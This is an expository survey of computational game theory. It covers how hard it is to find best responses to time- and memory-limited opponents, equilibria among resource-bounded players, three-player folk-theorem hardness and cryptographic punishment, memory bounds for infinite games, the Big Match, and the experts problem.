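Computing how much a player can earn against either kind of opponent is PSPACE-complete. Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs shows why an opponent with a small memory can be so hard to answer. The opponent can record which of the three pegs each disc is on in 128 bits. It treats each pair of the player's moves as an instruction to move a disc, defects until the whole tower is on another peg, and cooperates from then on. The shortest solution takes 2^64 − 1 disc moves, or about 3.7 × 10^19 rounds. Storing the player's moves would take 4.6 exabytes.

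Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule that gives the next move, so this opponent is easy to answer. Other puzzles have no known shortcut. In the general proof, the opponent's memory holds the state of a machine that can guess, and the player's moves supply the guesses. The opponent defects until the machine reaches a "yes", then cooperates. To know whether the player can ever earn more than 1 per round, the player has to know whether any series of guesses leads to a "yes".

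This is consistent with Gilboa's result that automata are easy to answer. Gilboa's method takes time polynomial in the size of the automaton's state table, and an opponent with N bits of memory is equivalent to an automaton with up to 2^N states. For N = 100, the table can have about 10^30 rows, while a circuit can describe the same opponent in a few thousand bits.

The length of the game, T, also matters. In the theorem about time limits, the input is at least as long as the game, so a list of T moves is short relative to the input. In the theorems about memory, T is written in binary, so 70 bits are enough to specify a game long enough for the Tower of Hanoi. If the game had to be short, the circuit problem would be in NP, because a player could check a proposed list of moves quickly. The in-place problem would still be PSPACE-hard, because even the opponent's first move can take exponential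 time to work out.

Chen and colleagues point out that polynomial memory is enough to find a best response to a memory-limited opponent, while the problem for time-limited opponents is NP-complete. Polynomial memory is also enough to answer time-limited opponents, because NP lies inside PSPACE. For example, a player can solve a formula with 100 variables by using a 100-bit counter to go through all 2^100 openings. So the contrast does not mean that memory-limited opponents are easier to answer. The difference is that polynomial memory is enough against an opponent with polynomial memory, but nobody knows whether polynomial time is enough against an opponent with polynomial time.

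### How much memory does a best response need?

A player can play a best response to a time-limited opponent by storing a list of T moves. Against a memory-limited opponent, T may be too large for a list to be practical, so the player has to work out its moves during the game. Chen and colleagues ask whether the player can do this with roughly as much memory as the opponent uses.

For in-place strategies, the answer depends on the open problem of whether DSPACE(n) and NSPACE(n) differ. DSPACE(n) is the class of problems that an ordinary machine can solve with memory proportional to the input length n. NSPACE(n) is the corresponding class for machines that can also guess, and that count as answering "yes" if any series of guesses leads to a "yes". If the two classes differ, then for every constant c, some in-place strategy of size S has no in-place best response smaller than c × (S + log T).

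The proof uses an opponent who simulates a guessing machine and cooperates only once the machine reaches a "yes". Suppose every such opponent had a best response within the size limit. Then an ordinary machine could play every in-place strategy up to that size against the opponent, one at a time. It could reuse the same memory for each trial, so it would need only memory proportional to the input. If any series of guesses led to a "yes", one of the trials would find it. Ordinary machines could therefore solve every problem in NSPACE(n) without guessing, and the two classes would be the same.

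Chen and colleagues conclude that carrying out a best response generally takes "much more space than the strategy itself". The theorem shows only that no constant factor works for all opponents. It doesn't establish how much extra memory any particular opponent requires, and many opponents have very small best responses. A player can always manage with memory on the order of (S + log T)², because Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that an ordinary machine can do the work of a guessing machine with roughly the square of the guessing machine's memory. The player can work out each move afresh within this limit, though doing so may take exponential time.

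## Which outcomes are stable when both players' time or memory is limited?

When both players are limited, a pair of strategies can be stable even though an unlimited player would gain by switching. Chen and colleagues therefore define equilibrium relative to a class of strategies, such as those that run in polynomial time. A pair is an equilibrium for the class if both strategies belong to it and neither player can earn more by switching to another strategy in the class.

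A tighter limit can destroy one equilibrium and create another. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018) give an example in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*. Two players receive the same n-bit number after a one-way function has scrambled it. A player who unscrambles it wins a point from an opponent who doesn't, and otherwise both get nothing. With no time limit, both players unscramble the number in equilibrium. Players limited to polynomial time have only a negligible chance of unscrambling it. If we ignore negligible gains, it is then an equilibrium for both to guess at random, because neither can carry out the strategy that would beat guessing.

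### Tests that only a looser limit allows a player to pass

Chen and colleagues prove that in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with average payoffs, two different limits on time or memory can also each have equilibria that the other lacks, even when the limits are quite close. Let f(n) and g(n) be limits on the number of steps a player can take when the history has length n. The result holds if f(n) is at least n log n and f(n) log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n). For limits on memory, it is enough that f(n) is at least log n and grows more slowly than g(n). So limits of n² and n³ steps have different equilibria, as do limits of log n and (log n)² bits, which are about 20 and 400 bits when n is a million.

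The proof uses an opponent who sets tests that a player can pass in time only under the looser limit. If the limits are n² and n³ steps in round n, ignoring constant factors, the opponent can set tests in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, and defect forever once it finds a mistake, as in Dargaj and Simonsen's construction. For each test, it picks a program from a list of all programs, returning to each one infinitely often. The player has to do the opposite of what that program would do in that round if it were given n² steps.

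No program limited to n² steps in round n can pass every test, because eventually the chosen program is the player's own, and it can't do the opposite of what it does. A player with n³ steps can pass by running the chosen program and doing the opposite. Simulating a program typically takes longer than running it directly by a logarithmic factor, which is why the theorem for time has an extra logarithm. In round 1,024, the chosen program has about a million steps. Simulating it might take the player 20 million, well within the n³ limit of about a billion.

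The opponent keeps to the tighter limit, so it can't check the answer to this test in round 1,024. But its limit grows as the history gets longer, and by round 4,600 it can take 21 million steps, enough to go back and check it.

One equilibrium under the looser limit pairs this opponent with a player who passes every test and defects forever if the opponent defects first. Both average 3 points per round. The tighter limit rules out the strategy that passes every test.

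To construct an equilibrium that exists only under the tighter limit, Chen and colleagues let the player choose between two options in round 1. Suppose that cooperating in round 1 selects an easy option, in which the two players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each averages 2, and anyone who breaks the pattern faces permanent defection. Defecting in round 1 selects the tests. The player's best average payoffs are:

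| Player's choice | Limit of n² steps | Limit of n³ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy option | 2 | 2 |
| Tests | 1 | 3 |

Under the tighter limit, the player does best to take the easy option, so the pair is in equilibrium. Loosening the limit ends the equilibrium because the player would then switch to the tests. Chen and colleagues also show that polynomial-time strategies and computable strategies each have equilibria that the other class lacks. They show the same for computable strategies and all strategies.

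### Do such strategies matter in ordinary games?

Limits on time or memory, like the requirement that strategies be computable, change which pairs of strategies are in equilibrium but barely change the payoffs that players can reach. Even finite automata can sustain any repeating cycle of moves that gives both players an average payoff of at least 1. A player who takes the easy option earns only 2, but two players using grim trigger would be in equilibrium under the same limit and earn 3 each.

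The tests also depend on average payoffs, under which a late punishment deters as well as an early one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a player in round 1,024 would gain 2 points immediately by defecting in the test, and would value a punishment that starts in round 4,600 at less than a trillionth of a point.

However, such tests are possible in a very wide range of games. Dargaj and Simonsen point out that Knoblauch's original strategy, which has no computable best response, was not known to be part of an equilibrium, so a player who used it might have been lowering its own payoff as well as its opponent's. They show how to build uncomputable tests into the agreed course of play so that the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, or even a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the strategies are in equilibrium after any history of play. This shows that a rational player could set such tests,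 but not that it would have any reason to prefer an equilibrium with them to a simpler one with the same payoffs.

In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues say that their results extend to general games in which two players have two moves each. The results can't extend to matching pennies, though. Dargaj and Simonsen note that in such a game, a best response needs no more resources than the opponent's strategy. So if neither player makes random choices, each could switch to a strategy that wins every round against the other's. They can't both be winning every round already, so no pair of such strategies is in equilibrium under any of these limits.

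Limits can have a larger effect when the players know the number of rounds, as the results on cooperation between automata show. Chen and colleagues leave open how tight the limits on their circuit and in-place strategies would have to be to sustain cooperation in that case.

### Can anyone find an equilibrium?

Limited players may be unable to find an equilibrium even when one exists. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can choose their moves at random, but finding one is hard even for two players who play only once. The problem is complete for *PPAD*, a class of search problems that always have a solution, though nobody knows an efficient way to find it.

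Finding a Nash equilibrium is easier when two players repeat the game. Michael Littman and Peter Stone found a polynomial-time method based on the folk theorem. The players agree on a cycle of moves, and if one departs from it, the other forces that player's payoff as low as possible. This lowest payoff is easy to compute with linear programming, a standard method of optimisation.

*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) shows that this advantage disappears with three players. Even computing the lowest payoff that two players can force on the third is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that connected points always differ.

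Suppose the network has ten points. Players 1 and 2 each name a point and a colour for it. Player 3 tries to guess which point one of them has named, and wins 1 if the guess is right or if the two colours break the rules. If a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can each pick a point at random and give its colour in that colouring, so player 3 wins only one time in ten. If no valid colouring exists, independent random choices will sometimes contradict each other, and player 3 can win at least 10.3% of the time. So anyone who could compute player 3's lowest payoff accurately could tell whether a valid colouring exists.

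Players might still find an equilibrium without computing this payoff. To rule this out, Borgs and colleagues add a *kibitzer*, or meddling onlooker, to an ordinary two-player game. In each round, the kibitzer suggests a different move to one of the players. That player pays the kibitzer however much more the suggested move would have earned in the original game than the move actually played, or receives the difference if it would have earned less. All other payoffs are 0.

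In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players cooperate, the kibitzer can name player 1 and suggest defecting. Player 1 would have earned 5 instead of 3 by defecting, so player 1 pays the kibitzer 2. If both defect, no suggestion earns the kibitzer anything. The three players' payoffs always add up to 0, and each can guarantee an average of at least 0, so each averages exactly 0 in equilibrium. Cooperation therefore can't be rewarded later, and the two original players have to defect in every round, even if the game never ends.

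For any original game, the two players must play one of its equilibria in every round, or the kibitzer could profit. A method for finding equilibria in repeated three-player games would therefore also find them in one-shot two-player games. Borgs and colleagues extend this result to approximate equilibria and to games whose only payoffs are −1, 0 and 1.

They also conclude that, with three or more players, no efficient general learning method can always be a best response when everyone else uses it, unless PPAD problems are easy. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) identifies a similar obstacle for a measure of regret designed for opponents who react to a player's moves. If every player kept this regret low, play would converge to a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, so minimising this regret directly may be intractable.

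### Punishing with a shared secret

In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman accept this proof but dispute its relevance to players with limited computation. Borgs and colleagues look for strategies that run in polynomial time, but they don't count a pair of strategies as an equilibrium if either player could gain by deviating, however much computation the deviation takes. Halpern, Pass and Seeman consider only deviations that also run in polynomial time, and they let players keep private notes between rounds.

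| | Borgs and colleagues | Halpern, Pass and Seeman |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategies | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Deviations that count | All | Polynomial time only |
| Private memory between rounds | None | Polynomial |
| Unproved assumption | PPAD problems have no efficient randomised solution | Secure public-key encryption exists |
| Finding an approximate equilibrium with three players | Intractable | Polynomial time, if players are patient enough |

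Private memory helps because players who share a secret can punish more easily. In the colouring game, players 1 and 2 could use shared random numbers to pick two points and then choose colours that suit that pair. They would never contradict each other, and player 3 would win only one time in ten even if the network had no valid colouring. In general, linear programming can find the best joint punishment efficiently, but the punishers have to coordinate without letting the victim predict their moves.

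Halpern, Pass and Seeman arrange this with *public-key encryption*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a matching private key can read it. Their strategy has three phases:

1. The players repeat a fixed sequence of moves that gives each of them a satisfactory average payoff.
2. If someone deviates, the others publish encryption keys by using their moves as 0s and 1s. One of them then picks a random number and sends it to the other punishers in encrypted form, again through its moves.
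3. The punishers use this number to generate a long sequence of apparently random moves, which they use to hold the deviator to its lowest payoff forever.

A kibitzer with unlimited time could break the encryption, predict every later move and gain from it, so the theorem of Borgs and colleagues still holds when deviating players have unlimited time. A polynomial-time kibitzer can gain only a negligible amount once the punishment starts.

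The punishment starts only after the players have exchanged keys, so the players must care enough about later rounds. If the exchange took 10,000 rounds, a discount factor of 0.999 would leave less than 0.005% of the game's total weight for the punishment. A discount factor of 0.999999 would leave about 99%. The theorem covers any fixed number of players and any error tolerance that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game, as long as the discount factor is close enough to 1.

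This equilibrium relies on threats that the punishers might not want to carry out, because punishing someone forever can lower their own payoffs. Halpern, Pass and Seeman therefore give a subgame-perfect version in which punishment lasts for a limited time and everyone then returns to the original sequence. This version has to remain an approximate equilibrium whatever the players have in their private memories. That is difficult because, once a public key is known, some short program contains the matching private key, even if nobody can find that program efficiently. In their solution, players stop using each key before anyone could gain much by knowing it.

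The argument also assumes that secure public-key encryption is possible. If P = NP, it is impossible, but PPAD problems are then easy too, so players could find an equilibrium of the one-shot game and repeat it. The difficult case is where PPAD problems are hard but secure public-key encryption is impossible.

### How small a gain can players ignore?

A polynomial-time player may have no best response, because it can always make a few more guesses at a secret key, and each guess slightly improves its chances. The usual solution is to ignore gains that shrink faster than any inverse polynomial as the key gets longer, but this works only if payoffs are too small for a tiny chance of winning to matter.

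Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Equilibria*, propose a definition that avoids this restriction. They compare the average payoffs of a strategy and a deviation over m independent plays. The strategy is part of a *pseudo-Nash equilibrium* if no deviation has the higher average noticeably more often than it has the lower one.

Suppose a player who deviates loses 1 point but has a 2^(−100) chance of breaking a code and winning 2^200 points. The expected gain is about 2^100 points. But the chance of breaking the code in a million plays is less than 1 in 10^24, so deviating almost always loses points overall.

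Psomas and colleagues prove that if players are in equilibrium in a game with unbreakable encryption, they remain in pseudo-Nash equilibrium when secure real encryption replaces it. This result holds partly because the definition of pseudo-Nash equilibrium changes what players want. A player who maximises expected payoff would try to break the code in this example, even with limited computing time.

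### Games with no equilibrium at all

A game has no equilibrium, even between players who ignore tiny gains, if more computation always brings a large gain. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, there is no equilibrium, because either player could always name a larger number. Halpern and colleagues construct a similar game for polynomial-time players, in which either player could always use more running time.

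For each n, the players receive about log n puzzles of increasing difficulty, each of which requires reversing a one-way function. A player is rewarded for solving more puzzles than the opponent. When n is 1,024, there are ten puzzles, with secrets of 10, 20 and so on up to 100 bits. Trying every possible secret takes about n steps for the easiest puzzle, n² for the next and n^10 for the hardest. If the players have unlimited time, it is an equilibrium for both to solve every puzzle. A polynomial-time player can't solve them all as n grows, so its opponent can solve more by choosing a larger polynomial as its time limit.

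The proof assumes that the one-way function is exponentially hard to reverse, which is stronger than assuming that one-way functions exist. If both players take at most n^r steps, each is very unlikely to solve more than 60r puzzles, but either could solve 60r + 1 by exhaustive search in roughly n^(60r+2) steps, which is still polynomial. Even for r = 1, this argument applies only when n is above 2^60, because smaller games don't have 61 puzzles. Halpern and colleagues compare the result to the "computational arms race" among Bitcoin miners, who earn money by solving puzzles and keep investing in better equipment.

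This arms race is possible because there is no largest polynomial. A fixed limit of T steps removes that problem, but Halpern and colleagues show that an equilibrium may still not exist if making a random choice takes time. In their example, two players play one round of matching pennies, then use their remaining steps to print as many characters as they can. Whoever prints more gets 1 bonus point.

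Suppose T is 100. A program with a fixed move uses one step for it and can print 99 characters, while a program that tosses a coin first can print at most 98. If either player tosses a coin, at least one of them would gain by switching to the best fixed move and printing 99 characters. But if both use fixed moves, the loser at matching pennies would gain by switching to the other move. Nash's theorem doesn't apply, even with finitely many programs, because it assumes that players can randomise between them without using any of their time. If coin tosses didn't count towards the limit, as in Ben-Porath's model, both players could choose their move at random and still print 99 characters.

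Loosening the limit can also produce an equilibrium. Players who learn from experience need to consider the strategies their opponents use, and in equilibrium those strategies must also be best responses. Computable strategies are not enough, because some of them have only uncomputable best responses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses *limit-computable* strategies instead. A program can approximate such a strategy with a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can generally tell when it has settled.

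In any multiplayer game with computable rules, there are limit-computable strategies, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to them, for which each player's chance of playing close to a best response approaches 1 as play continues. This doesn't give real players a way to use these strategies, because a player has to move at a definite time, when its current guess may still be wrong.

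## Can a player trade program size, delay and memory for one another?

Theorems about stable outcomes usually limit either time or memory. In practice, a player can often use less of one resource by using more of another, as Bowling and colleagues did when they replaced 900 core-years of computation with 10.9 terabytes of stored values. How much of one resource it takes to replace another depends on the game.

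### A game that takes n! states to win

Engineers use infinite games to design controllers for machines and software. One player is the controller, and the other is its environment, which is everything the controller can't control. The two players move a token along the arrows of a graph forever. Randour (2025) explains in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that a winning strategy is a blueprint for a controller that works correctly whatever the environment does.

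In many of these games, the winner depends on what happens infinitely often. A *Muller condition* colours the points of the graph and lists certain sets of colours. The controller wins if the set of colours that the token visits infinitely often is on the list. Suppose a robot in a corridor can enter room A or room B, and must then return to the corridor. If the only set on the list is {corridor, A, B}, the robot has to keep visiting both rooms. A strategy that depends only on the robot's current position fails, because it always chooses the same room. One bit of memory, recording the last room visited, is enough to alternate. In a similar example, Randour points out that a coin flip can replace the bit. A robot that flips a coin each time it chooses a room will visit both infinitely often with probability 1.

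Other Muller conditions require far more memory. In *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*, Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz study a game in which the environment names one of n letters in each round and the controller answers with a number from 1 to n. The controller wins if the largest number it gives infinitely often equals the number of different letters the environment names infinitely often. For example, if the environment eventually alternates between A and C, the controller must answer 2 infinitely often and eventually stop giving higher numbers.

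The controller can't know which letters will keep coming up, but it can win by listing the letters in order of their last appearance. When the environment names a letter, the controller answers with that letter's position in the list and then moves the letter to the front:

| Environment's letter | List before | Controller's answer | List after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, B, C | 3 | C, A, B |
| A | C, A, B | 2 | A, C, B |
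| C | A, C, B | 2 | C, A, B |
| A | C, A, B | 2 | A, C, B |

Letters that stop appearing end up at the back. If k letters keep appearing, they eventually fill the first k places, and every later answer is at most k. The letter in place k stays there until the environment names it, so the controller gives the answer k infinitely often.

The list has n! possible orders, so an automaton that plays this way has n! states. Dziembowski and colleagues prove that no winning automaton has fewer. The proof is by induction on n, starting from n = 1, where one state is enough. Suppose the result holds for n − 1 letters. If the environment stops naming A, the automaton still has to win with the other letters. Some repeating sequence of all those letters therefore takes the automaton round a loop of at least (n − 1)! states. It never answers n on this loop, because the environment could repeat the sequence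 forever, and then only n − 1 letters would keep appearing.

There is a similar loop without B, another without C, and so on. No two of these loops can share a state. If the loop without A and the loop without B shared one, the environment could alternate between them. It would then name all n letters infinitely often, and the automaton would never answer n. So the automaton has n separate loops of at least (n − 1)! states each, or at least n! states in total. The full proof also joins the loops into a larger one, so that the same argument works for n + 1.

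With 20 letters, the automaton needs about 2.4 × 10^18 states. But 62 bits are enough to record the order of the letters, since log2(20!) is just over 61. Even a plain list with 5 bits per letter takes only 100 bits.

### Size, latency and space

The state count combines quantities that a designer would want to know separately. Gelderie (2012), in *Strategy Machines and their Complexity*, therefore models a controller as a Turing machine and distinguishes three measures:

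- *Size* is the size of the machine's fixed program.
- *Latency* is the number of steps between the opponent's move and the machine's answer.
- *Space consumption* is the amount of tape it uses.

A machine for the 20-letter game can keep its list on a tape with one letter in each cell. When the environment names a letter, the machine writes it in the first cell, carries the letter that was there to the second cell, and so on until it reaches the old copy of the new letter. Its answer is the number of cells it has changed. During this pass, the program must track the new letter, the letter it is carrying and the count, which takes at most about 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 internal states.

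| | Size | Latency | Space consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton with a full table | 2.4 × 10^18 states | 1 step | None |
| Machine with a list on tape | About 8,000 states | At most about 40 steps | 20 letters, or about 86 bits |

A delay of 40 steps therefore allows a vastly smaller program. Enlarging the program, however, saves little memory. A machine with Q internal states and s bits of tape can be in at most Q × s × 2^s different situations, and it needs at least 20! of them to win this game. With 8,000 internal states, it needs at least 43 bits of tape. Doubling the size of the program lowers this minimum by only about one bit.

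Gelderie proves upper and lower bounds on the size, latency and space consumption of controllers for several classes of infinite games. He shows that controllers of polynomial size exist for Muller games in general and for Streett games, in which a controller that keeps receiving a certain kind of request must also keep answering it.

Dziembowski and colleagues had earlier shrunk the program another way, by splitting one huge automaton into many small parallel ones. In the letter game, each place in the list has its own small automaton, and one more handles the moves and updates. Each has a size proportional to n, so the whole system grows like n² instead of n!. If a Turing machine can check a Muller condition's list of winning sets in polynomial memory, a system of polynomial size is enough for that condition. But the system may take many internal steps before it answers, so the smaller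 size can mean a longer delay.

Some games require enormous controllers even with this method, because there are far more winning conditions than small systems. But nobody has given an explicit example of such a game. Dziembowski and colleagues show that finding one would solve a major open problem, which is to name a specific function that a certain restricted kind of circuit can't compute.

### Beyond the number of states

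*The Many Faces of Strategy Complexity* (Main, 2025) treats memory, randomness and representation as separate aspects of a strategy's complexity. Much of the research on memory is about how many states a player needs. For games on graphs in which each of n players tries to reach a target, Main proves that n² + 2n memory states (15 for three players) are enough for a satisfactory Nash equilibrium, however large the graph is.

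Two strategies with the same number of memory states can differ in how easy they are to describe. Suppose a robot on a square grid has to reach the centre, and each coordinate runs from −1,000 to 1,000. A table with one move for each position has about four million entries. The robot could instead follow a short rule, going left if it is to the right of the centre, right if it is to the left, and otherwise up or down as needed. This rule works on a grid of any size. Both the table and the rule are called "memoryless" because the move depends only on the current position.

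If a quantity in the game has no upper limit, such as a player's money, even a memoryless strategy may need an infinite table. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (Ajdarów, Main and colleagues, 2025) uses strategies that group the values into intervals. A player might follow one rule with fewer than 100 coins, another with 100 to 999, and a third with 1,000 or more. Given such a strategy, the paper's methods can check in polynomial memory whether it reaches a target with a high enough probability.

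The value of randomness depends on when a player can use it. If players have unlimited memory and forget nothing, tossing all their coins before the game works as well as tossing one at each move. Main and Randour show that this is no longer true when memory is finite. Suppose a player has to win infinitely many rounds of endless rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random in every round achieves this with probability 1 and needs no memory. But a player who uses chance only to choose the starting state of a finite automaton fails, because an opponent with a large enough automaton can identify how the player's automaton plays and then beat it, as Ben-Porath showed.

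Randour criticises the usual preference for strategies with few states, because what counts as simple depends on how the strategy is represented. He mentions decision speed as a rarely explored measure. He also sees no general theory yet for measuring a strategy's complexity independently of its representation.

### The Big Match

Dean Gillette introduced the Big Match in 1957. In each round, player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1, and player 1 tries to guess the number. One player's gain is the other's loss. The game continues for as long as player 1 guesses 0. The first time player 1 guesses 1, the result of that round repeats forever:

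| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 guesses 0** | Player 1 gets 1 and the game continues | Player 1 gets 0 and the game continues |
| **Player 1 guesses 1** | Player 1 gets 0 in every round from now on | Player 1 gets 1 in every round from now on |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin in every round. Player 1 can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as it likes, but only with the right kind of memory.

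Suppose player 1 has a clock but no memory, so its chance of guessing 1 depends only on the round. If player 1 is certain to guess 1 eventually, player 2 can always pick 0, and player 1 ends up with 0 forever. If player 1 might never guess 1, there is a round after which its chance of ever guessing 1 is below 1%. Player 2 can pick 0 through that round and 1 afterwards, which keeps player 1's long-run average to at most 0.01.

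Finite memory without a clock is no better, even if player 1 hides its memory and updates it at random. Player 2 starts by picking 1 in a random 1% of rounds and 0 in the others. Some of player 1's memory states may be dead ends, from which it will never guess 1 whatever player 2 does. From any other state, some series of picks gives a positive chance that player 1 guesses 1. Player 2's random picks keep producing such series, and because there are finitely many states, the chances stay above some fixed positive number. So player 1 eventually either reaches a dead end or guesses 1, and a guess of 1 is wrong 99% of the time. Player 2 waits until one of these has almost certainly happened, then picks 1 forever. Player 1 again averages little more than 0.01.

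David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a good strategy for player 1 in 1968. Player 1 fixes a number N and keeps track of k, the number of times player 2 has picked 0 minus the number of times it has picked 1. In each round, player 1 guesses 1 with probability

1/(k + N + 1)².

This guarantees a long-run average of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9. For N = 9, player 1 begins with a 1% chance of guessing 1. If player 2 keeps picking 0, the chance falls so quickly that player 1 has a 90% probability of never guessing 1, and so of collecting a point in every round. If player 2 picks 1 more often than 0, the chance rises, and it reaches 100% once 1 is nine picks ahead.

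The counter takes about log2 T bits after T rounds, or about 20 bits for a million rounds. In 2016 Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký found strategies that guarantee almost 1/2 with only about log log T bits. Apart from constant factors, that is between 4 and 5 bits for a million rounds. The player counts only a random sample of player 2's picks. If the sample contains about log T of the first T rounds, the count can't go above that, and storing it takes about log log T bits.

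Two years later, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman showed that a player with a clock needs only one bit of memory, even though a clock alone is useless in the Big Match, and so is any finite memory alone. Their player updates the bit at random and keeps it secret. The secrecy is essential. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that if the opponent can see the memory, no fixed number of memory states lets player 1 guarantee more than a negligible average, even with a clock. Player 2 can defend itself by choosing at random from a finite list of strategies, each of which uses the round number and the visible memory to pick its next number.

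Theorists count the clock separately because it shows the same time whatever the players do. A player can read the round number from a scoreboard or a calendar without storing it. *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (2014) describes games in which a player with finite memory has no chance of winning, but a player who chooses moves using only the current position and the round number has some chance. With a clock, a player can run a risk of 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, and have a 50% chance of avoiding it forever. A finite automaton has only finitely many probabilities to choose from, so it can't keep lowering the risk.

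Which strategy uses the least memory depends on whether the player has to run the clock itself. If it does, the clock and the extra bit together take 21 bits over a million rounds, which is no better than Blackwell and Ferguson's counter and several times the log log T figure.

### Following the best of n experts

In the *experts problem*, a player follows the advice of one of n experts each day for T days. At the end of each day, the player learns every expert's loss, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad that expert's advice was. The player's regret is its total loss minus that of the best expert.

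Multiplicative weights, the learning rule that Assos and colleagues studied as an opponent, solves this problem with a program of a few lines. If the player sets the learning rate well, its expected regret is at most √(T ln n / 2). With a million experts and a million days, that is about 2,600, or 0.0026 per day. But the player has to keep a running total for every expert, a requirement that *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* attributes to existing methods in general. A million totals of 20 bits each take 2.5 megabytes, far more than the program.

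Srinivas and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem*, asked how well a player can do with less memory. They assume that the data arrive in a stream that the player can't store or replay. To achieve an average regret of δ per day, a player needs memory for at least about

n/(δ²T)

experts, ignoring constant factors.

This formula is easiest to derive when each expert's costs vary at random from day to day around a fixed average. Measuring an average to within δ takes about 1/δ² days. A player with room for S experts can test them in n/S batches, keeping the best one found so far. Testing them all takes n/(Sδ²) days, which can't exceed T, so S must be at least n/(δ²T). With a million experts, a million days and δ = 0.01, the player tests 10,000 experts at a time for 10,000 days each. A longer game reduces the memory needed, so with 100 million days the player needs room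 for only 100 experts.

A player can't rely on such tests if an opponent sets the losses, because an expert with a poor early record may turn out to be the best overall. The memory the player needs then depends on whether the opponent can react. A *fixed* opponent chooses all the losses before the game. Peng and Zhang gave the first method that brings average regret toward zero against any fixed opponent while using memory that grows more slowly than n.

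Two papers from 2023 improved on Peng and Zhang's bound on total regret, which grows like T^(4/5) when the player has memory for about √n experts. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* reduces this to T^(2/3). Peng and Rubinstein, in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, reduce it to √T, the same growth rate as with unlimited memory. For a general memory size S, Peng and Rubinstein's bound is about √(nT/S), which nearly matches the lower bound that Srinivas and colleagues proved.

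The exponents show only part of the improvement, because the T^(4/5) and T^(2/3) bounds also contain a factor of n². With 100 experts, n² is 10,000. Since any player's regret is at most T, the T^(4/5) bound guarantees nothing until the game has lasted 10^20 days, and the T^(2/3) bound nothing until it has lasted 10^12.

An *adaptive* opponent sees which experts the player has followed and can set later losses accordingly, for example by raising an expert's loss as soon as the player starts to rely on it. Peng and Rubinstein prove that memory for roughly √n experts is then both necessary and sufficient for the player's average regret to vanish. Against a fixed opponent, the player can manage with far less memory if the game is long enough. Peng and Zhang show that an even stronger adaptive opponent can force the player to use memory proportional to n. In a repeated game the other players usually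 see past moves, so the results for adaptive opponents are the relevant ones.

The figure of √n leaves out factors that matter in practice. Peng and Rubinstein's upper limit for their method is proportional to

√n × log²(nT) × log(1/ε)/ε

words of memory, where ε sets how much average regret the player accepts. With a million experts, a million days and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 18 million if the logarithms are natural. A player who stored a total for every expert would need only a million words. Unless the constant in front is small, the method's guarantee beats the simple table only when there are about a billion experts or more.

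## Should computation be capped or charged for?

A player has a reason to economise on time, memory or program size only if these resources are scarce. Game theorists model this scarcity in two ways. Under *capped computation*, a player cannot use strategies above a fixed limit but can use all others without penalty. Under *charged computation*, a player can use any strategy, but a charge for its computation reduces the payoff. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) traces caps to Neyman and charges to Rubinstein.

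A player capped at 1,000 states will use all of them if that gains even a cent, but can't buy another. A player who pays for each state stops adding them when the next one would cost more than it earns. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2010) argue for charges because players can often expand their computing power when that is profitable and cut it when it isn't. Their example is an employer training a salesperson, where longer training prepares the salesperson for more situations but costs more. They also describe a case that suits a cap, in which countries trying to break each other's codes may be willing to spend so much that only the available technology limits them.

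Formally, a cap is a special kind of charge that is zero up to the limit and infinite above it. In practice, the two differ in how players respond to higher stakes. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, a capped player's best strategy stays the same because the ranking of the available strategies doesn't change, whereas a player who is charged may use more computation.

### Machine games

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, propose a general model of charged computation called a *machine game*. Each player chooses a Turing machine, which reads the player's private information as a string of bits, may toss coins, and outputs a move. A *complexity function* assigns a number to each machine on each input. Each player's utility depends on all the players' information, their moves and the complexity of their machines.

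Complexity can mean running time, memory or program size. It can vary with the input, because a program may be fast on one number and slow on another. Since utility can depend on the complexity of everyone's machines, the model also covers a player who only wants to finish before a rival. The complexity function can include the cost of switching to a different strategy. A player who could gain one cent by switching will stay put if switching costs two cents, which is a reason to treat approximate equilibria as stable.

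In Halpern and Pass's opening example, a player gets a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A right answer earns $2, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is.

A player who answers by tossing a coin is right half the time and loses $499 on average. Working out the answer earns $1 more than passing, so it is worthwhile only if the computation costs less than $1. Suppose that testing an n-bit number costs n³ billionths of a dollar. Testing a 100-bit number then costs a tenth of a cent, and testing a 500-bit number costs 12.5 cents. At 1,000 bits the cost reaches $1, and for longer numbers the player does better to pass than to run the full test.

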